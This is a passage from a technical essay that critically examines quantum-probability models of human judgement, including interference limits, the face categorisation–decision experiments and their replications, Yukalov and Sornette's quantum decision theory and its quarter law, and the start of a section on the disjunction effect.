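The converse is false. If a person is in state $a_1$ and $B$ is at 45 degrees to $a_1$, asking A first changes nothing, so A does not interfere with B. But the probability of answering $A_1$ and then $B$ is 1/2, while that of answering $B$ and then $A_1$ is 1/4.

The proof assumes that the share of people who answer $B$ when B comes first doesn't depend on whether the experimenter will ask A next. This may not hold if participants know in advance which questions they will be asked.

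### How large the interference can be

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the inner product of two arrows is never larger than the product of their lengths. For a single arrow $\psi$, the term $\mathrm{Tr}(\rho A_iBA_j)$ is the inner product of $BA_i\psi$ and $BA_j\psi$, whose lengths are $\sqrt{p_i}$ and $\sqrt{p_j}$. (The same argument works for a density operator, with $\sqrt\rho$ in place of $\psi$ and a trace in place of the inner product.) Each cross term is therefore at most $\sqrt{p_ip_j}$ in size, and

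$$P(B) \le \sum_i p_i + \sum_{i\ne j}\sqrt{p_ip_j} = \Big(\sum_i\sqrt{p_i}\Big)^2.$$

This limit requires knowing how often people give each answer to A. We can get rid of those weights by writing $p_i = P(A_i)P(B|A_i)$ and using the inequality again:

$$\Big(\sum_i\sqrt{P(A_i)}\sqrt{P(B|A_i)}\Big)^2 \le \sum_i P(A_i)\,\sum_i P(B|A_i) = \sum_i P(B|A_i).$$

For example, suppose 5 per cent of people who answer $A_1$ go on to choose an option, compared with 10 per cent of those who answer $A_2$. Under classical probability, the rate when question A isn't asked can't exceed 10 per cent. A projective quantum model allows up to 15 per cent. A rate of 20 per cent would rule out every such model, whatever its dimension or phases.

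The same reasoning applies to "not B", whose probability is $1 - P(B)$. With two answers to A, this gives a lower limit:

$$P(B) \ge P(B|A_1) + P(B|A_2) - 1.$$

The lower limit matters only when both conditional rates are high, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where 97 and 84 per cent of players defected once they knew the opponent's move and the limit is 81 per cent. Cheon and Takahashi get a lower limit of 2 per cent for the same experiment because they represent the unknown case as a superposition of the two states that people have when they know the opponent's move. These states need not be at right angles, so their sum may not have length 1, and Cheon and Takahashi rescale it. If the weights are unknown, their formula allows any probability from 0 to 1, which they describe as trivial. The limits above exclude some probabilities because they are derived by treating the two known cases as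 answers to a single question, at right angles to each other.

### Extra constraints in two dimensions

In a plane, every answer is a single direction, so the symmetry that Lüders' rule imposes on conditional probabilities always applies:

$$P(B|A_1) = P(A_1|B).$$

This property, called reciprocity, is a strong requirement. The commuter in the earlier example carries an umbrella on 90 per cent of days with rain forecast, but rain is forecast on only 75 per cent of the days they carry one.

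A two-dimensional model must also obey the sum rule from the face example, $P(B|A_1) + P(B|A_2) = 1$. Busemeyer, Wang and Lambert-Mogiliansky (2009), in *Empirical comparison of Markov and quantum models of decision making*, call this double stochasticity, because every row and column of the table of conditional probabilities sums to 1. They report that it often fails in experiments, including those on the disjunction effect. Both properties also hold in higher dimensions if every answer is a single direction.

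In a two-dimensional model, the sum rule sets the limits that don't depend on the weights to 1 and 0, so they rule nothing out. The main way to refute such a model is to check its pair of conditional rates, because the phase can be adjusted to fit the gap.

### The face experiment

According to *Applying Quantum Principles to Psychology* (2014), James Townsend and colleagues devised the categorisation–decision task in 2000 to test a Markov model. In this classical model, a person moves from one mental state to another with fixed probabilities, here by first settling on a category and then moving to an action. Such a model obeys the law of total probability. For each type of face, about a quarter of Townsend's 138 participants violated the law significantly, compared with about seven people expected by chance.

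Busemeyer and colleagues repeated the task with the 26 students described earlier. They used 34 photographs of men, half altered to look narrow with thick lips and half wide with thin lips. In the cover story, participants visited a planet with two colonies, the mostly friendly Adoks ("good guys") and the mostly hostile Lorks ("bad guys"). Narrow faces belonged to Lorks, and wide faces to Adoks, 60 per cent of the time. Attacking was the right response to 70 per cent of Lorks and 30 per cent of Adoks. Participants were told these tendencies in words, without the numbers, and saw after each trial whether they had been right.

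A participant's own guess at the category adds no information about the face, so the best policy is to attack every narrow face, whether or not the participant categorises it first. This succeeds with probability $0.6\times0.7+0.4\times0.3 = 0.54$.

For narrow faces, the gap was the one described earlier, 0.59 after categorising against 0.69 without, and 20 of the 26 participants differed in this direction (p = 0.018). The two paths to "attack" have probabilities 0.07 and 0.52, so the phase of the two-dimensional model comes from

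$$\cos\theta = \frac{0.69-0.59}{2\sqrt{0.07\times0.52}} \approx 0.26,$$

which makes $\theta$ about 1.31 radians. Tull and Ozawa print the phase as $1.31\pi$. That angle has a cosine of −0.56 and would give an attack rate of 0.38, so the $\pi$ looks like a slip. Busemeyer and colleagues report a cosine of 0.333. They used data pooled over both question orders and set the two conditional attack rates to 0.40 and 0.60, so that they add up to 1. The observed rates were 0.43 and 0.63.

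The size limits were easily met here. The paths to "withdraw" have probabilities 0.10 and 0.31, which allow an interference of at most $2\sqrt{0.10\times0.31} \approx 0.35$ in either direction, so any attack rate between about 0.24 and 0.94 would have been within the limits.

Participants sorted 84 per cent of the wide faces as "good" and attacked 35 per cent of those. They attacked 52 per cent of the ones they sorted as "bad". The total probability of attack is 0.37, close to the 0.39 observed when they only chose an action. No phase makes a two-dimensional model fit these data. Tull and Ozawa attribute this to the formula for $\cos\theta$, but the formula gives about 0.04, which is a valid cosine. The model fails because the data violate the sum rule, which requires the two conditional attack rates to add up to 1. They add up to 0.87, so the vector for "attack" would be too short, and changing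 the phase does not change its length.

The results for narrow faces also violate reciprocity when we include the trials on which participants chose an action before categorising the face. After attacking a narrow face, participants categorised it as "bad" 85 per cent of the time, but after categorising one as "bad", they attacked it only 63 per cent of the time. Reciprocity requires these percentages to be equal.

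The trials in reverse order raise a bigger problem, which affects models in any number of dimensions. A gap of 0.10 between the two attack rates requires order differences that add up to 0.10. The joint frequencies for narrow faces were almost the same in both orders:

| Response to narrow faces | Category first | Action first |
|---|---|---|
| "good" and attack | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| "bad" and attack | 0.52 | 0.51 |
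| "good" and withdraw | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| "bad" and withdraw | 0.31 | 0.29 |

So there is an interference effect with practically no order effect, a combination that the proof above excludes. The premise that failed is that a later question doesn't affect an earlier response. Participants attacked 60 per cent of narrow faces when a question about the category was still to come, and 69 per cent when it wasn't. No sequence of instruments can produce that difference, because the action came first in both conditions.

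Busemeyer and colleagues, following Townsend, suggest that people who expected to report a category silently settled on one before choosing an action, whatever order the questions came in. This would explain the numbers, because the silent judgement would decohere the state. But then the action-first trials don't test order, and the effect depends on what participants expect. Practice or fatigue could also have contributed to the gap, because all the single-question trials came in the last block, after six blocks of paired questions.

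### Adding dimensions

Busemeyer and colleagues responded to the failure for wide faces with a four-dimensional model, with one dimension for each combination of category and action. Each category is a plane in this model, so the sum rule no longer applies. The state starts evenly split between attacking and withdrawing, then rotates while the person deliberates.

One part of the rotation pushes people towards attacking if the face is "bad" and withdrawing if it is "good". With this part alone, the interference is exactly zero, which the paper notes may be unexpected in a quantum model. This part never moves any of the state between "good" and "bad", so the questions about the action and the category are still compatible, meaning that they commute.

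To get interference, they add a rotation with strength $\gamma$ that represents cognitive dissonance, the tendency to adjust beliefs to fit actions. Someone leaning towards attacking comes to see the face as "bad". With both rotations, the two questions no longer commute. The corresponding Markov model's attack rate remains a weighted average even with the same dissonance term.

For wide faces, they set $\gamma$ to zero and reproduce all four rates. For narrow faces, they fix a different parameter, and the model gives an attack rate of 0.74 instead of the observed 0.69. Each fit uses three free parameters for four numbers, which they call "not very impressive at this point". They also have no explanation of why dissonance should operate on narrow faces but not on wide ones. The model can produce the effect for one type of face and not the other, but it doesn't predict which type will show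 it.

### Replications

Wang and Busemeyer (2016), in *Interference effects of categorization on decision making*, ran three further experiments with 721 students. In the first, wide faces usually belonged to the bad guys for some participants. The pattern hardly changed, so the effect depends on the "bad" label, not the shape of the face. Over the first two experiments, the mean gap was 3.5 percentage points for mostly-bad faces, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.8 to 5.3. For mostly-good faces it was 0.8 points, and the interval included zero. Robert Nosofsky repeated the second experiment with 18 participants and found gaps of 11 points for mostly-bad faces and zero for mostly-good faces.

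The third experiment varied how often the appropriate action paid off. The rates for mostly-bad faces were:

| Experiment | Attack after "good" | Attack after "bad" | Attack, action only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, 26 people | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 2016, first | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| 2016, second | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 2016, third, 60% payoff | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
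| 2016, third, 80% payoff | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The effect appears again in most of these experiments, but without the large gap that made the 2009 result so striking. In 2009, the rate for the action alone was well above both conditional rates, so no weighted average of the two could equal it. In the first replication it was only one point above the higher conditional rate, and in the others it was between the two.

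A classical model can therefore fit the later data if people sort faces differently when nobody asks them to. In the second experiment, they would have to regard about 96 per cent of the mostly-bad faces as "bad" when they only choose an action, compared with 76 per cent when they report a category. Wang and Busemeyer argue against such a large shift. Asking for the category should draw attention to it and make the sorting more accurate, so people should call more of these faces "bad" when they report a category. In their first experiment, people also sorted faces almost identically whether or not a decision about the action followed. But the argument is indirect, because nobody observed how people sorted faces when they weren't asked to.

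Wang and Busemeyer also included trials on which the computer announced the category and participants only chose an action. In the second experiment, the gap on these trials was about 3 points for mostly-bad faces and −3 points for mostly-good ones. A Markov model also predicts a gap here, because the two conditions weight the categories differently. The computer labelled 60 per cent of the mostly-bad faces "bad", whereas participants gave that label to 76 per cent. These trials therefore do not distinguish the models.

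At the 80 per cent payoff the gap on the ordinary trials disappears, and any of the three ways of getting zero could be responsible. An average of zero may also hide differences between people. For mostly-good faces in the first experiment, 33 of the 169 participants had a large discrepancy between their two attack rates, when chance would produce only about 17 such participants. Some of them attacked more when they categorised first, and others attacked less. Phases that differ from person to person would cause this, but so would ordinary shifts in a person's strategy from one block to the next.

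## What conditions did Yukalov and Sornette set?

Commuting operators and missing coherence are hard to recognise in a person. Vyacheslav Yukalov, a theoretical physicist, and Didier Sornette, who studies risk and finance, wanted conditions that depend on the kind of decision someone faces. In a 2013 comment, they objected that most quantum modellers assume interference and then fit it to the data that suggested it. They wanted a theory to specify in advance which decisions can show interference. Their own quantum decision theory, which they had been developing since 2008, treats every decision as a quantum measurement.

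### Prospects, utility and attraction

A prospect is an option together with whatever is still unresolved about it. Suppose people are deciding whether to buy a ticket for an open-air concert, and nobody knows if it will rain. The actions are $A_1$, buying, and $A_2$, not buying. The unresolved event $B$ has the outcomes $B_1$, rain, and $B_2$, dry weather. (In the earlier sections, A was the intermediate question. Here A is the final choice and B is what remains open.)

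The action and the weather each get a space of their own. The decision maker's state $\rho$ is a density operator on the combined space, which has one dimension for each pairing of an action with a kind of weather. The prospect of taking action $A_n$ while the weather is open is the arrow

$$\pi_n = A_n \otimes (b_1B_1 + b_2B_2),$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are complex numbers that weight the two outcomes. The probability of choosing the prospect is $\langle\pi_n|\rho|\pi_n\rangle$. Multiplying this out gives

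$$p(\pi_n) = \underbrace{|b_1|^2\,p(A_nB_1) + |b_2|^2\,p(A_nB_2)}_{f(\pi_n)} \;+\; \underbrace{2\,\mathrm{Re}(b_1^*b_2\,c_n)}_{q(\pi_n)}.$$

Here $p(A_nB_1)$ is the joint probability of action $A_n$ and rain, and $c_n$ is the off-diagonal entry of $\rho$ that links "$A_n$ and rain" with "$A_n$ and dry". In the 2013 comment both weights are effectively 1, so $f$ is the right-hand side of the law of total probability and $q$ is the deviation from it.

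Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, 60 per cent of people buy a ticket if they know it will rain, and 80 per cent buy one if they know it will stay dry. Then $f = 0.70$ for buying and 0.30 for not buying. If only 45 per cent buy without knowing the weather, $q$ is −0.25 for buying and +0.25 for not buying.

The two values of $q$ cancel because the $p$'s add up to 1 and so do the $f$'s. Yukalov and Sornette call this the alternation condition. Their early papers *Processing Information in Quantum Decision Theory* (2008) and *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement* (2011) make it the centre of their account of the disjunction effect, because without it there are too few equations to fix the probabilities. The interference terms always cancel in a projective model, but prospect operators do not add up to the identity, so the condition restricts the decision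 maker's state. The real part of $b_1^*b_2(c_1+c_2)$ has to be zero. Here $c_1 + c_2$ is the coherence between rain and dry weather when we ignore the action, so the unresolved event must show no interference on its own.

Yukalov and Sornette call $f$ the utility factor and $q$ the attraction factor. They take $f$ to measure how useful an option is and $q$ to collect feelings, biases and subconscious reactions. For a choice between gambles, they set

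$$f(\pi_n) = \frac{U(\pi_n)}{\sum_m U(\pi_m)},$$

where $U$ is the expected utility. Two gambles worth 30 and 20 on average get utility factors of 0.6 and 0.4. They justify this by Bohr's correspondence principle, under which quantum theory must reduce to classical theory when quantum effects vanish. But the principle only makes $f$ a classical probability. It does not make $f$ proportional to utility, and in the classical theory of expected utility people take the better gamble every time. The proportional rule is a separate assumption about behaviour, and every value of $q$ in the tests below depends on it or on a similar choice of $f$.

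### Four kinds of event

Yukalov and Sornette sort events into four classes, and only the last allows interference:

- A simple event has no parts. Someone buys a ticket for an indoor concert, where the weather doesn't matter, and $q = 0$.
- A union of disjoint events is one of several outcomes that exclude each other. The share of people who buy either a seat or a standing ticket is the sum of the two shares, and again $q = 0$.
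- A factorised composite event combines events that are each definite. Someone knows it will rain and buys a ticket anyway. The probability is $p(A_1B_1) = p(A_1|B_1)\,p(B_1)$, and $q = 0$.
- An entangled composite event contains an event that stays unresolved. Someone buys a ticket for the open-air concert before the weather is known. Here $q$ can differ from zero, though it need not.

They summarise this by saying that interference requires a decision under uncertainty. It is hard, however, to tell a simple event from an entangled one. Someone who buys the open-air ticket without thinking about the weather faces the same uncertainty as someone who hesitates because of the weather. In the model, the first person's probability of buying is $p(A_1B_1) + p(A_1B_2)$, which is $f$, and the second person's is $f + q$. In their 2016 paper, they say that an unresolved event describes deliberation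 between possibilities and differs from the plain union "rain or dry". So the classification depends on what the person is thinking about, which an observer cannot tell from the situation.

This also explains how interference arises in the theory. The action and the weather belong to separate spaces, so their operators commute, and questions that commute never interfere in the sense defined earlier. If an experimenter asks about the weather first and ignores the answer, the probability of buying remains $f$. Yukalov and Sornette get a nonzero $q$ by assigning a different operator to the choice when the weather is open. That operator represents "buys, and is in the superposition $b_1B_1 + b_2B_2$ about the weather" rather than just "buys", so their $q$ compares the probabilities of two different events.

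Yukalov and Sornette illustrate the entangled case with the double-slit experiment, where $A_n$ is a detector's click and $B$ is the passage through an unknown slit. The analogy is loose because the slit and the place of arrival concern one electron, and the interference stripes appear whenever nothing records the slit. Feynman did not have to require that the electron end up in a particular superposition of slits.

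The classification is also hard to apply to ordinary choices, because it is unclear what counts as the unresolved event. In a choice between two gambles with stated odds, Yukalov and Sornette take it to be the decision maker's confidence, where $B_1$ is trust in the experiment and in one's own judgement, and $B_2$ is doubt. That makes every choice between gambles an entangled prospect. A respondent to an opinion poll could doubt the pollster in the same way, yet they class poll answers as events without interference.

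### Is the prospect entangled?

In quantum theory, a state of two systems is entangled if it cannot be written as a product of one state for each system. The arrow $A_1\otimes B_1 + A_2\otimes B_2$ is entangled, but the prospect $A_n \otimes (b_1B_1 + b_2B_2)$ is not, because it is a product.

Their 2015 paper on POVMs concedes this but calls it unimportant, because the superposition of rain and dry weather is not an event anyone can test. What matters, on their view, is whether the prospect's operator can be built from the operators of testable events. The operator is

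$$A_n \otimes \big(|b_1|^2B_1 + |b_2|^2B_2 + \text{off-diagonal terms}\big),$$

where $A_n$, $B_1$ and $B_2$ now stand for projectors. The off-diagonal terms connect rain with dry weather, and no combination of the projectors $B_1$ and $B_2$ produces them. They call such an operator entangled.

This definition is consistent but nonstandard. It depends on which questions count as testable. If a psychologist found a question whose "yes" answer corresponded to the superposition and added its projector to the list, the same prospect would no longer be entangled.

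The definition also makes the condition nearly empty. The attraction factor $q$ consists of exactly the contributions from the off-diagonal terms, and a prospect counts as entangled exactly when it has such terms. It follows from these definitions that $q$ can be nonzero only for entangled prospects. The condition does add a modelling rule, that people represent an unresolved event by a superposition and not by a union, but this is a psychological claim that the theory of measurement doesn't settle.

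### Must the decision maker's state be entangled too?

In later papers, Yukalov and Sornette added a requirement on the state. In their 2016 paper, they state as a theorem that $q$ can be nonzero only if both the prospect and the decision maker's state are entangled. Their proof covers product states, $\rho = \rho_A\otimes\rho_B$, with one part for the action and one for the weather.

In such a state, the off-diagonal entry factorises. It becomes $c_n = p(A_n)\,c$, where $c$ is the coherence between rain and dry weather in $\rho_B$. Hence

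$$q(\pi_n) = p(A_n)\,k, \qquad k = 2\,\mathrm{Re}(b_1^*b_2\,c).$$

Summing this over the actions gives $k$, because the probabilities $p(A_n)$ add up to 1. But the sum must be zero under the alternation condition, so $k = 0$ and every $q(\pi_n)$ is zero.

The result makes psychological sense. In a product state, the action and the weather are independent, so a person is equally likely to buy a ticket whether it rains or not, and not knowing the weather makes no difference. The proof relies on the alternation condition, but if we dropped that condition and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1 instead, each prospect would still have probability $p(A_n)$, the same as when the weather is known.

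A state given by a single arrow is entangled whenever it is not a product, but a density operator that is not a product can still be a mixture of products. The action and the weather are then correlated, but the standard definition counts the state as unentangled. In *Quantum theory of measurements as quantum decision theory*, Yukalov and Sornette (2015) use this definition and claim, without proof, that $q$ can be nonzero only if the state is entangled. The claim is false as stated.

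For a counterexample, set $b_1 = b_2 = 1$ and mix two products in equal parts:

$$A_1\otimes\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(B_1+B_2) \quad\text{and}\quad A_2\otimes\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(B_1-B_2).$$

Each of the four combinations of action and weather has probability 1/4, so both utility factors are 1/2. The off-diagonal entries are $c_1 = +1/4$ and $c_2 = -1/4$, so the attraction factor $q$ is $+1/2$ for $A_1$ and $-1/2$ for $A_2$. The prospects get probabilities 1 and 0, which add up to 1 as required. The state is not entangled, yet the attraction factor is as large as it can be. The claim would hold if each product in the mixture had to satisfy the alternation condition separately, but Yukalov and Sornette impose the condition only on the state as a whole.

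Yukalov and Sornette cannot avoid this case by considering only single arrows (pure states), because they hold that a decision maker is always an open system who carries memories of other people and must be described by a density operator. They remark that isolating a decision maker for the laboratory would require surgery to delete all memory. Their remaining requirement is that the action and the unresolved event be correlated, which also happens in classical probability.

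Their *Quantum probabilities of composite events in quantum measurements with multimode states* (2013) gives an earlier statement of the theorem that uses "separable" more narrowly, for a state with no off-diagonal entries. Such a state shows no interference, but this is the familiar result that interference requires coherence.

### One space or two

The planar models in the earlier sections produce interference without entanglement. They represent both questions as directions in one space, so there is no second system to be entangled with. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) treats the disjunction effect this way, splitting the projector for the choice into parts that pass through each answer to the other question. Yukalov and Sornette argue that such models are illegitimate, and their conditions can be general only if this is right.

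Their main reason is that Lüders' rule is symmetric for single directions, unlike classical conditional probabilities. They argue that the rule gives only the probability of a transition between states.

The symmetry need not hold for larger subspaces. Yukalov and Sornette grant this in 2016 but say that it does not help, because the rule still gives only 0 and 1 for commuting questions. They get this result by assuming that commuting questions have the same answers under different names. The commuter's umbrella is a counterexample. Rain is forecast on 40 per cent of days, the commuter carries an umbrella on 48 per cent, and both happen on 36 per cent. In a four-dimensional space, "rain forecast" is a plane that contains one direction with an umbrella and one without. The two questions commute, and Lüders' rule gives the classical values of $0.36/0.40 = 0.9$ for an umbrella given a forecast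 of rain and $0.36/0.48 = 0.75$ for a forecast of rain given an umbrella.

Yukalov and Sornette use the same four-dimensional space, with one factor for each question. They define the conditional probability as $p(A_n|B_\alpha) = p(A_nB_\alpha)/p(B_\alpha)$. Each of their operators represents an answer to one question and leaves the other question open. Applying Lüders' rule to these operators gives the same expression, so their preferred definition is a special case of the rule they reject.

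They also suggest removing the larger subspaces with a technique from physics, which adds a tiny disturbance to split an answer covering several directions into separate answers. In the commuter's case, this would split "umbrella" into "umbrella with rain forecast" and "umbrella without rain forecast". But these answer a more detailed question than the experimenter asked.

*Quantum probabilities of composite events* also objects that the usual interference formula carries no information, because it merely rewrites $p(A_n) = p(A_n)$. This is correct as algebra, but the formula relates measurements from two experiments, one in which people answer B before A and one in which they answer only A, so the data can contradict it. Splitting $p$ into $f + q$ also rewrites a single trace as the sum of its diagonal and off-diagonal parts.

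Models in which every answer is a single direction require a symmetry that the results of the face experiment violated. The symmetry objection therefore counts against those models, but it is not a reason to abandon the single space.

### The quarter law

The conditions determine when $q$ may differ from zero, but not by how much. Yukalov and Sornette estimate its size with the quarter law, which they regard as the theory's main advantage over models with fitted phases.

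They treat $q$ as a random quantity that varies between people and from one moment to the next. It lies between −1 and 1, and the alternation condition gives it a mean of zero. With no further information, they assume that all values in this range are equally likely, so the density is 1/2 everywhere. Then they calculate

$$q_+ = \int_0^1 \tfrac12\,q\,dq = \tfrac14, \qquad q_- = \int_{-1}^0 \tfrac12\,q\,dq = -\tfrac14,$$

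and conclude that the average size of $q$ is 1/4. To predict a choice between two options, they add 0.25 to the utility factor of the more attractive one and subtract 0.25 from the other.

However, the integral $q_+$ is only half the average size of $q$, because it runs over the positive values, which make up half of the distribution, and counts the rest as zero. The average of $|q|$ is $q_+ - q_- = 1/2$. In *Quantum decision theory in simple risky choices*, Favre, Wittwer and colleagues (2016) list three families of other distributions that also give $q_+ = 1/4$. But in all three the sizes are spread symmetrically around 1/2, so the average size is again 1/2. If the uniform assumption were applied consistently to two equally useful options, it would add 1/2 to one probability and subtract 1/2 from the other, and predict that everyone chooses the more attractive option.

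The range from −1 to 1 is also too wide. Probabilities cannot leave the interval from 0 to 1, so an option with $f = 0.1$ cannot have $q = -0.25$. Favre and colleagues deal with this by cutting off any prediction below 0 or above 1. The quantum formula is stricter still. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $c_n$ is at most $\sqrt{p(A_nB_1)\,p(A_nB_2)}$ in size, and since $2xy \le x^2 + y^2$ for any two numbers,

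$$|q(\pi_n)| \le 2|b_1||b_2|\sqrt{p(A_nB_1)\,p(A_nB_2)} \le f(\pi_n).$$

With two unresolved outcomes, interference can at most double an option's utility factor. The quarter law does not account for this limit. Its derivation uses only the facts that $p$ and $f$ are probabilities and that $q$ is unknown, without any phases or operators.

### Three predictions

The law gives only the size of $q$, so the sign has to come from a separate rule. For gambles, the rule multiplies the ratio of the first gamble's largest gain to the second's by the ratio of the second gamble's chance of the worst outcome to the first's. If the product is above 1, the first gamble is more attractive.

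Yukalov and Sornette applied the law to two choices from Kahneman and Tversky's work on prospect theory. The first was between a 45 per cent chance of 6 units and a 90 per cent chance of 3. Both gambles are worth 2.7 on average, so each has a utility factor of 0.5. The rule gives $2 \times 0.10/0.55 \approx 0.36$, so the riskier gamble is less attractive. The second choice offered the same prizes at chances of 0.1 per cent and 0.2 per cent. The product is almost 2, so the larger prize is more attractive. They also applied the law to a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, in which players did not know the opponent's move.

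| Option | $f$ | Predicted share | Observed share | Observed $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units at 45%, against 3 units at 90% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.14 | −0.36 |
| 6 units at 0.1%, against 3 units at 0.2% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.73 | +0.23 |
| Cooperating, opponent's move unknown | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.37 | +0.27 |

The second and third predictions are close. The first is off by 0.11, slightly more than the 0.1 error Yukalov and Sornette allow, though they count it as agreement.

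The Prisoner's Dilemma result is weaker evidence than it looks. The utility factor of 0.10 is an observation, taken from what players did when they knew the opponent's move. The theory did not predict the sign of $q$ either. *Quantum probabilities of composite events* starts from the expectation that positive and negative values cancel across players, which would leave the average rate of cooperation at 0.10. Since the data disagree, it describes a "spontaneous breaking" of this symmetry and attributes it to a human inclination to cooperate. Only the size of $q$, 0.25, is a prediction, and it conflicts with the formula for $q$. With $f = 0.10$, interference can raise cooperation to 0.20 at most, so no state or weights can produce the predicted 0.35 or the observed 0.37.

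### Larger tests

Favre and colleagues, who include Yukalov and Sornette, tested the law on individuals. Twenty-seven people each made 200 choices between a sure sum and a chance to win 50 Swiss francs. The researchers grouped the choices by the utility factor of the risky option and subtracted $f$ from the observed frequency in each group to get $q$. They left out groups with unanimous choices, because there the subtraction could have understated $q$.

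When Favre and colleagues pooled everybody's choices, the average size of $q$ was 0.17. When they averaged within each person first, it was 0.21. Both averages have a standard error of 0.01, so they lie about eight and four standard errors below 0.25. They report group-level agreement with the law because 0.25 lies within one standard deviation (0.10 and 0.05) of each average. But the standard deviation measures how much individual values differ, rather than how precise the average is. They acknowledge that the standard error doesn't account for the gap, and suggest that their participants were not representative. They also found that the law fits most individuals poorly. At equal utility factors, 224 choices gave $q = -0.29$ for the risky option, which has the sign that their rule predicts and is closer in size to 0.25.

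A value near a quarter doesn't have to reflect feelings. Someone who always takes the option with the higher expected value will never take a risky option with $f = 0.3$, which gives $q = -0.3$, and will always take one with $f = 0.8$, which gives $q = +0.2$. When the utility factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average size of this person's $q$ is exactly 1/4. Leaving out unanimous groups would remove such a person from the analysis, but not someone who follows the same policy and occasionally slips. One of the 27 participants seems to have chosen almost entirely by expected value. For someone like this, the quarter comes from setting $f$ proportional to utility, a rule they don't follow.

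Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory*, again with Yukalov and Sornette among them, replaced the quarter law with a fitted formula. In their data, 142 people chose between the same 91 pairs of gambles on two occasions, two weeks apart. For the utility factor, they used a probabilistic form of cumulative prospect theory, a standard model in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains. The attraction factor for option A over option B was

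$$q_A = \min(f_A,\,1-f_A)\,\tanh\!\big(a(U_A - U_B)\big),$$

where $U$ is a second utility function, one that falls steeply for large losses. This form happens to respect the limit $|q| \le f$.

They estimated the parameters from the first round of choices and used them to predict the second. Two extra parameters for the whole group reduced the squared error in predicted choice frequencies from 0.76 to 0.59. The improvement was statistically significant in the first round, and the model fitted about two thirds of individuals better with $q$ than without it. The share of individual choices predicted correctly rose only from 73 to 74 per cent. The attraction factor was small except for gambles with large losses, so its typical size was not 0.25. Their addition to prospect theory is an extra aversion to large losses, and a classical economist could add the same term.

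The study also tested the idea that choice is inherently random. If people choose an option with probability $p$ on each occasion, independently, they switch with probability $2p(1-p)$. With no fitted parameters, this formula matched the general pattern of switching but predicted too many switches for evenly balanced pairs. The fit improved when participants were divided into 103 who tended to follow the majority and 39 who did not. Any theory of random choice makes the same prediction, so the result does not favour a quantum theory.

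Other work has moved further from a fixed quarter. *A Subjective Model of Human Decision Making Based on Quantum Decision Theory* (2021) builds $q$ from several components, one for each subconscious influence, and holds that nobody can determine its exact form because the irrational part of a decision is too unstable. *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) surveys such calibrations and reports that the average attraction factor agrees with the quarter law within statistical error. It also describes a version of $q$ with terms for framing, time pressure, memory and aspiration that predicted choices better than cumulative prospect theory and three machine-learning methods. That result supports modelling these influences, but it is not evidence for the number 1/4, which the fitted versions do not use, or for interference, since a classical model could include the same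 terms.

### The same formula without quantum theory

Yukalov later gave up the quantum interpretation. *How brains make decisions* (2014), a paper with Sornette, stresses that the theory does not treat the brain as a quantum object and calls quantum techniques the most straightforward way to describe the brain's two modes, reasoning and feeling. Favre and colleagues compare Hilbert spaces to calculus, which Newton developed for the planets although nothing about it is specific to them. By 2023, Kovalenko and colleagues were writing that the theory can be stated without quantum terminology. They moved the quantum material to an appendix but still described $q$ as interference.

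Yukalov and Yukalova (2026), in *Dynamic probabilistic decision networks*, reject the quantum description. They argue that the brain is a classical object, so a classical theory must be able to describe how it works without Hilbert spaces, wave functions or operators. In their view, the quantum formalism also introduces parameters whose values can be found only by fitting them to the experiments they are supposed to explain. They add that if cognition were quantum, the brain would have to be quantum too, which contradicts the neurophysiological evidence.

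That last step contradicts the position Yukalov defended in 2014, and it doesn't follow. A classical brain does not rule out a useful quantum model, because a coarse description of a classical system can have quantum-like features, as the first section explained. The argument does show that a quantum model cannot be necessary.

Yukalov and Yukalova keep $p = f + q$, the alternation condition and the values ±1/4, with new reasons for each. They say that reason ($f$) and emotion ($q$) should be added because psychologists describe them as additive and because they occur in different parts of the brain. They also require that $p$ reduce to $f$ when emotions vanish. This excludes the product $f \times q$ but not $f \times (1+q)$, so the sum is a convenient choice, not the only possible one. Any probability can be written as $f$ plus some remainder, so the formula has content only if something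 independent of the choice frequencies fixes $q$.

Their theory also lets the attraction factor $q$ change over time. The 2016 paper proposed that it shrinks exponentially as a person receives more information, while the utility factor stays the same. In the 2026 version, people in a network depart less from the rational choice as they learn of each other's choices. Its example is the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory.

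The new derivation of the quarter law corrects the old range. An attraction factor must lie between $-f$ and $1-f$, so a positive one lies between 0 and $1-f$. Without knowing $f$, Yukalov and Sornette set it to its midpoint of 1/2. A positive attraction factor then lies between 0 and 1/2, and the midpoint of that range, 1/4, is now a typical size. But every prediction in the table starts from a known $f$, and then the same reasoning gives $(1-f)/2$ for a positive attraction factor. For the two pairs of gambles, where $f = 0.5$, this is still 0.25. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, where $f = 0.10$, it is 0.45, which would have 55 per cent of players cooperating instead of the observed 37 per cent.

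## Does the disjunction effect show interference?

The disjunction effect is one of the main reasons psychologists give for using quantum models. The effect is a violation of the sure-thing principle, which Leonard Savage made an axiom of rational choice in 1954. Under this principle, someone who prefers an option if an event occurs, and also prefers it if the event doesn't occur, should prefer it before knowing which. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir reported that people often violate the principle.

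### The founding experiments

*The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992) reports a two-stage gamble in which 98 students imagined that they had just played a game with an even chance of winning \$200 or losing \$100, and decided whether to play it again. According to *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993), the students first read that they had won. A week later they read that they had lost, and ten days after that they read that they would learn the result only after deciding. Each version was mixed in with other problems to hide the connection. Most students chose to play again after a win and after a loss, but only 36 per cent did when they didn't know the result. Three separate groups of 71 students each saw only one version, and their rates were almost the same.

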